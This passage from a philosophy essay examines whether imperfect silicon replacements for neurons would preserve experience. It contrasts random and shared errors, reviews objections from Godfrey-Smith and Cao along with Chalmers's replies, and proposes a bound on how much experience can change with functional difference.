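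Ordinary variation in neural activity is evidence that experience tolerates small copying errors only if that variation doesn't change experience, and some of it may not be noise. According to *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, some researchers regard variability in the cortex as irreducible noise, while others attribute it to shifting hidden states that may matter for behavior. Spike trains that look random can also be produced deterministically, as they are by the model neurons in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*. If some of the variation in a real brain reflects changes in alertness or attention, experience may well vary with it.

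People's failure to notice a change is also weak evidence that none occurred, because the change may have been too small to notice or too brief to remember. The argument from noise therefore can't establish that a replica's experience would be identical to the original's.

A transition table can include a neuron's firing probability, so moment-to-moment noise produces different runs of the same organization. A chip with a slightly different firing probability has a different organization, even on occasions when it does exactly what the neuron would have done. The noise is therefore evidence that experience is robust to differences between runs, but an inexact replica would preserve experience only if experience were also robust to differences between tables.

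Slower changes in the brain, such as the strengthening of connections, are better evidence about tables. Red things seem to look much the same from one day to the next despite these changes, which suggests that at least some changes in organization make little difference to experience. But living brains also regulate themselves. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) describes mechanisms, partly supported by glia, that keep neural activity within bounds. A chip without these mechanisms could start with a deviation no larger than a neuron's and then drift much further.

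At best, the argument supports tolerance only within a fixed range of functional differences from a particular brain, not the general tolerance principle, which the brain–rock series refutes.

### Random errors and biased ones

Random errors in many neurons tend to cancel, unlike errors the neurons share. Stringer's *High precision coding in visual cortex* describes recordings from about 20,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Single neurons were unreliable, but the population's combined activity was enough to distinguish lines whose angles differed by about 0.34 degrees. This threshold was nearly 100 times smaller than the one mice show in their behavior.

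Suppose 20,000 chips replace such a population, and each chip's firing rate has an independent random error that is typically 10 percent. The error in the average rate is then typically

10% / √20,000 ≈ 0.07%.

If every chip instead fires 1 percent too fast, the average is 1 percent too high. Each of these chips is ten times as accurate as a typical chip with random errors, but the error in their average is about 14 times as large.

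Feedback can make a shared error much worse. In a simple loop of model neurons where each spike triggers 0.98 further spikes on average, a burst of activity dies out after about 50 spikes. If a million connections are each 3 percent too strong or too weak at random, the average hardly changes. If all of them are 3 percent too strong, each spike triggers about 1.01 more and a burst can grow without limit. Inhibition restrains such growth in real brains, but a shared error could weaken the inhibition too.

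The brain's tolerance of brief random deviations doesn't show that it would tolerate a constant bias of the same size, just as a ship that can safely roll five degrees to either side may not be safe with a permanent five-degree list. The argument from noise is much more convincing for chips whose errors are random and independent, and whose average behavior stays within the range over which the neurons they replace normally drift. Engineers would also have to check for errors that the chips share, which tests of one chip at a time could easily miss.

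### Doubts about exact copies

Some philosophers doubt that a silicon brain could be even a close copy of a biological one. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates the worry that computers can't do what brains do from the worry that they are made of the wrong stuff. He reads Godfrey-Smith as raising the first worry.

Godfrey-Smith argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree, and that living cells and computer chips have little in common at a fine grain. Inside a cell, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by biasing this random motion in useful directions. Operating also changes how neurons respond, whereas engineers design chips to avoid such changes. As chips replace neurons, he says, the person's internal workings and behavior must both change more and more. He concludes that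 we are not compelled to think the resulting system has the kind of experience people have.

Cao's doubts concern what a replacement part would have to do. Neurons communicate partly through substances such as nitric oxide that spread between cells without using synapses. In fruit flies, glial cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviors, including startle responses. The relevant unit may sometimes be a branch of a neuron, or a group of branches, rather than the whole cell. Simulating all this chemistry on a chip would be hard, because even a single interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate for less than a millisecond. Cao suggests that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) adds that tradeoffs between energy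 and information limit which materials could support a mind.

Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that Godfrey-Smith fails to connect metabolism to experience, largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules.

These doubts are a stronger objection to exact copies than to near ones, because a single feature that silicon can't reproduce rules out an exact copy. To rule out a useful near-copy, a critic has to show that the missing features make a large difference to experience. Cao grants that researchers can already simulate typical responses for a few sophisticated capacities within a plausible margin of error, but mainly doubts that anyone could do the same for everything a brain does.

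### Applying the principle to real replacements

To those who doubt that silicon could duplicate a brain's function, Chalmers replies that the principle of organizational invariance doesn't apply without an isomorph. He gives the same reply to Searle's case of paralysis. He adds that gradual replacement is surely possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary to accept the principle only for those systems.

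This protects the principle, and Cao agrees that her doubts are compatible with it, but it also means the principle applies to very little. The student essay *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness* argues that the principle becomes trivial if only brains can have a brain's organization. This is too strong, because the principle would still exclude theories on which two brains with the same organization feel different because of a chemical detail with no functional role. In practice, though, no two living brains match exactly either. The principle also implies nothing about a patient whose brain parts are replaced with chips accurate to one part in a trillion, just as it implies nothing about a patient whose brain parts are replaced with pebbles.

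A bound on how fast experience changes with organization would distinguish the two patients. Suppose the finished silicon brain differs from the original by 0.01 in functional organization, and experience changes by at most *K* per unit of organizational difference, on a scale where complete fading from full intensity counts as 1. The errors can then change the experience by at most 0.01*K*. This limit is 0.02 if *K* is 2, a change the patient might never notice, but it is 1 if *K* is 100, which would not rule out a complete loss of experience. Any effect of the material itself would be additional.

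Chalmers's arguments about perfect chips give no value for *K*. The version of the fading argument that allows small errors offers some support for a bound, but only if we trust introspection in a partly silicon brain. The argument from noise also offers some support, though it covers only errors like those that already occur in brains.

Given such a bound, Godfrey-Smith's objection depends on how large the functional differences between living and silicon systems are. He thinks they are enormous, in which case even a modest *K* would allow the systems' experiences to differ completely. The bound would also allow their experiences to be alike, because it sets only an upper limit. A functionalist could reply that most of what happens inside a cell should add little to the functional distance. Godfrey-Smith himself describes cells as producing consistent results from vast numbers of mostly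 meaningless molecular movements, which gives this reply some support, since a copy might need to reproduce only the results. He would answer that these small effects also shape how a cell changes with use, which he considers important for cognition. Experiments could show how much such details affect behavior, but the functionalist needs to know how much they affect experience.

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel and Pober develop an argument that doesn't rely on copies. It starts from the many sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe. If the argument succeeds, a system can be conscious without closely matching a human brain, so it is less worrying that silicon replicas would be inexact. But the argument doesn't establish whether a patient's headache would feel the same after the operation, or whether she would still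 have one.
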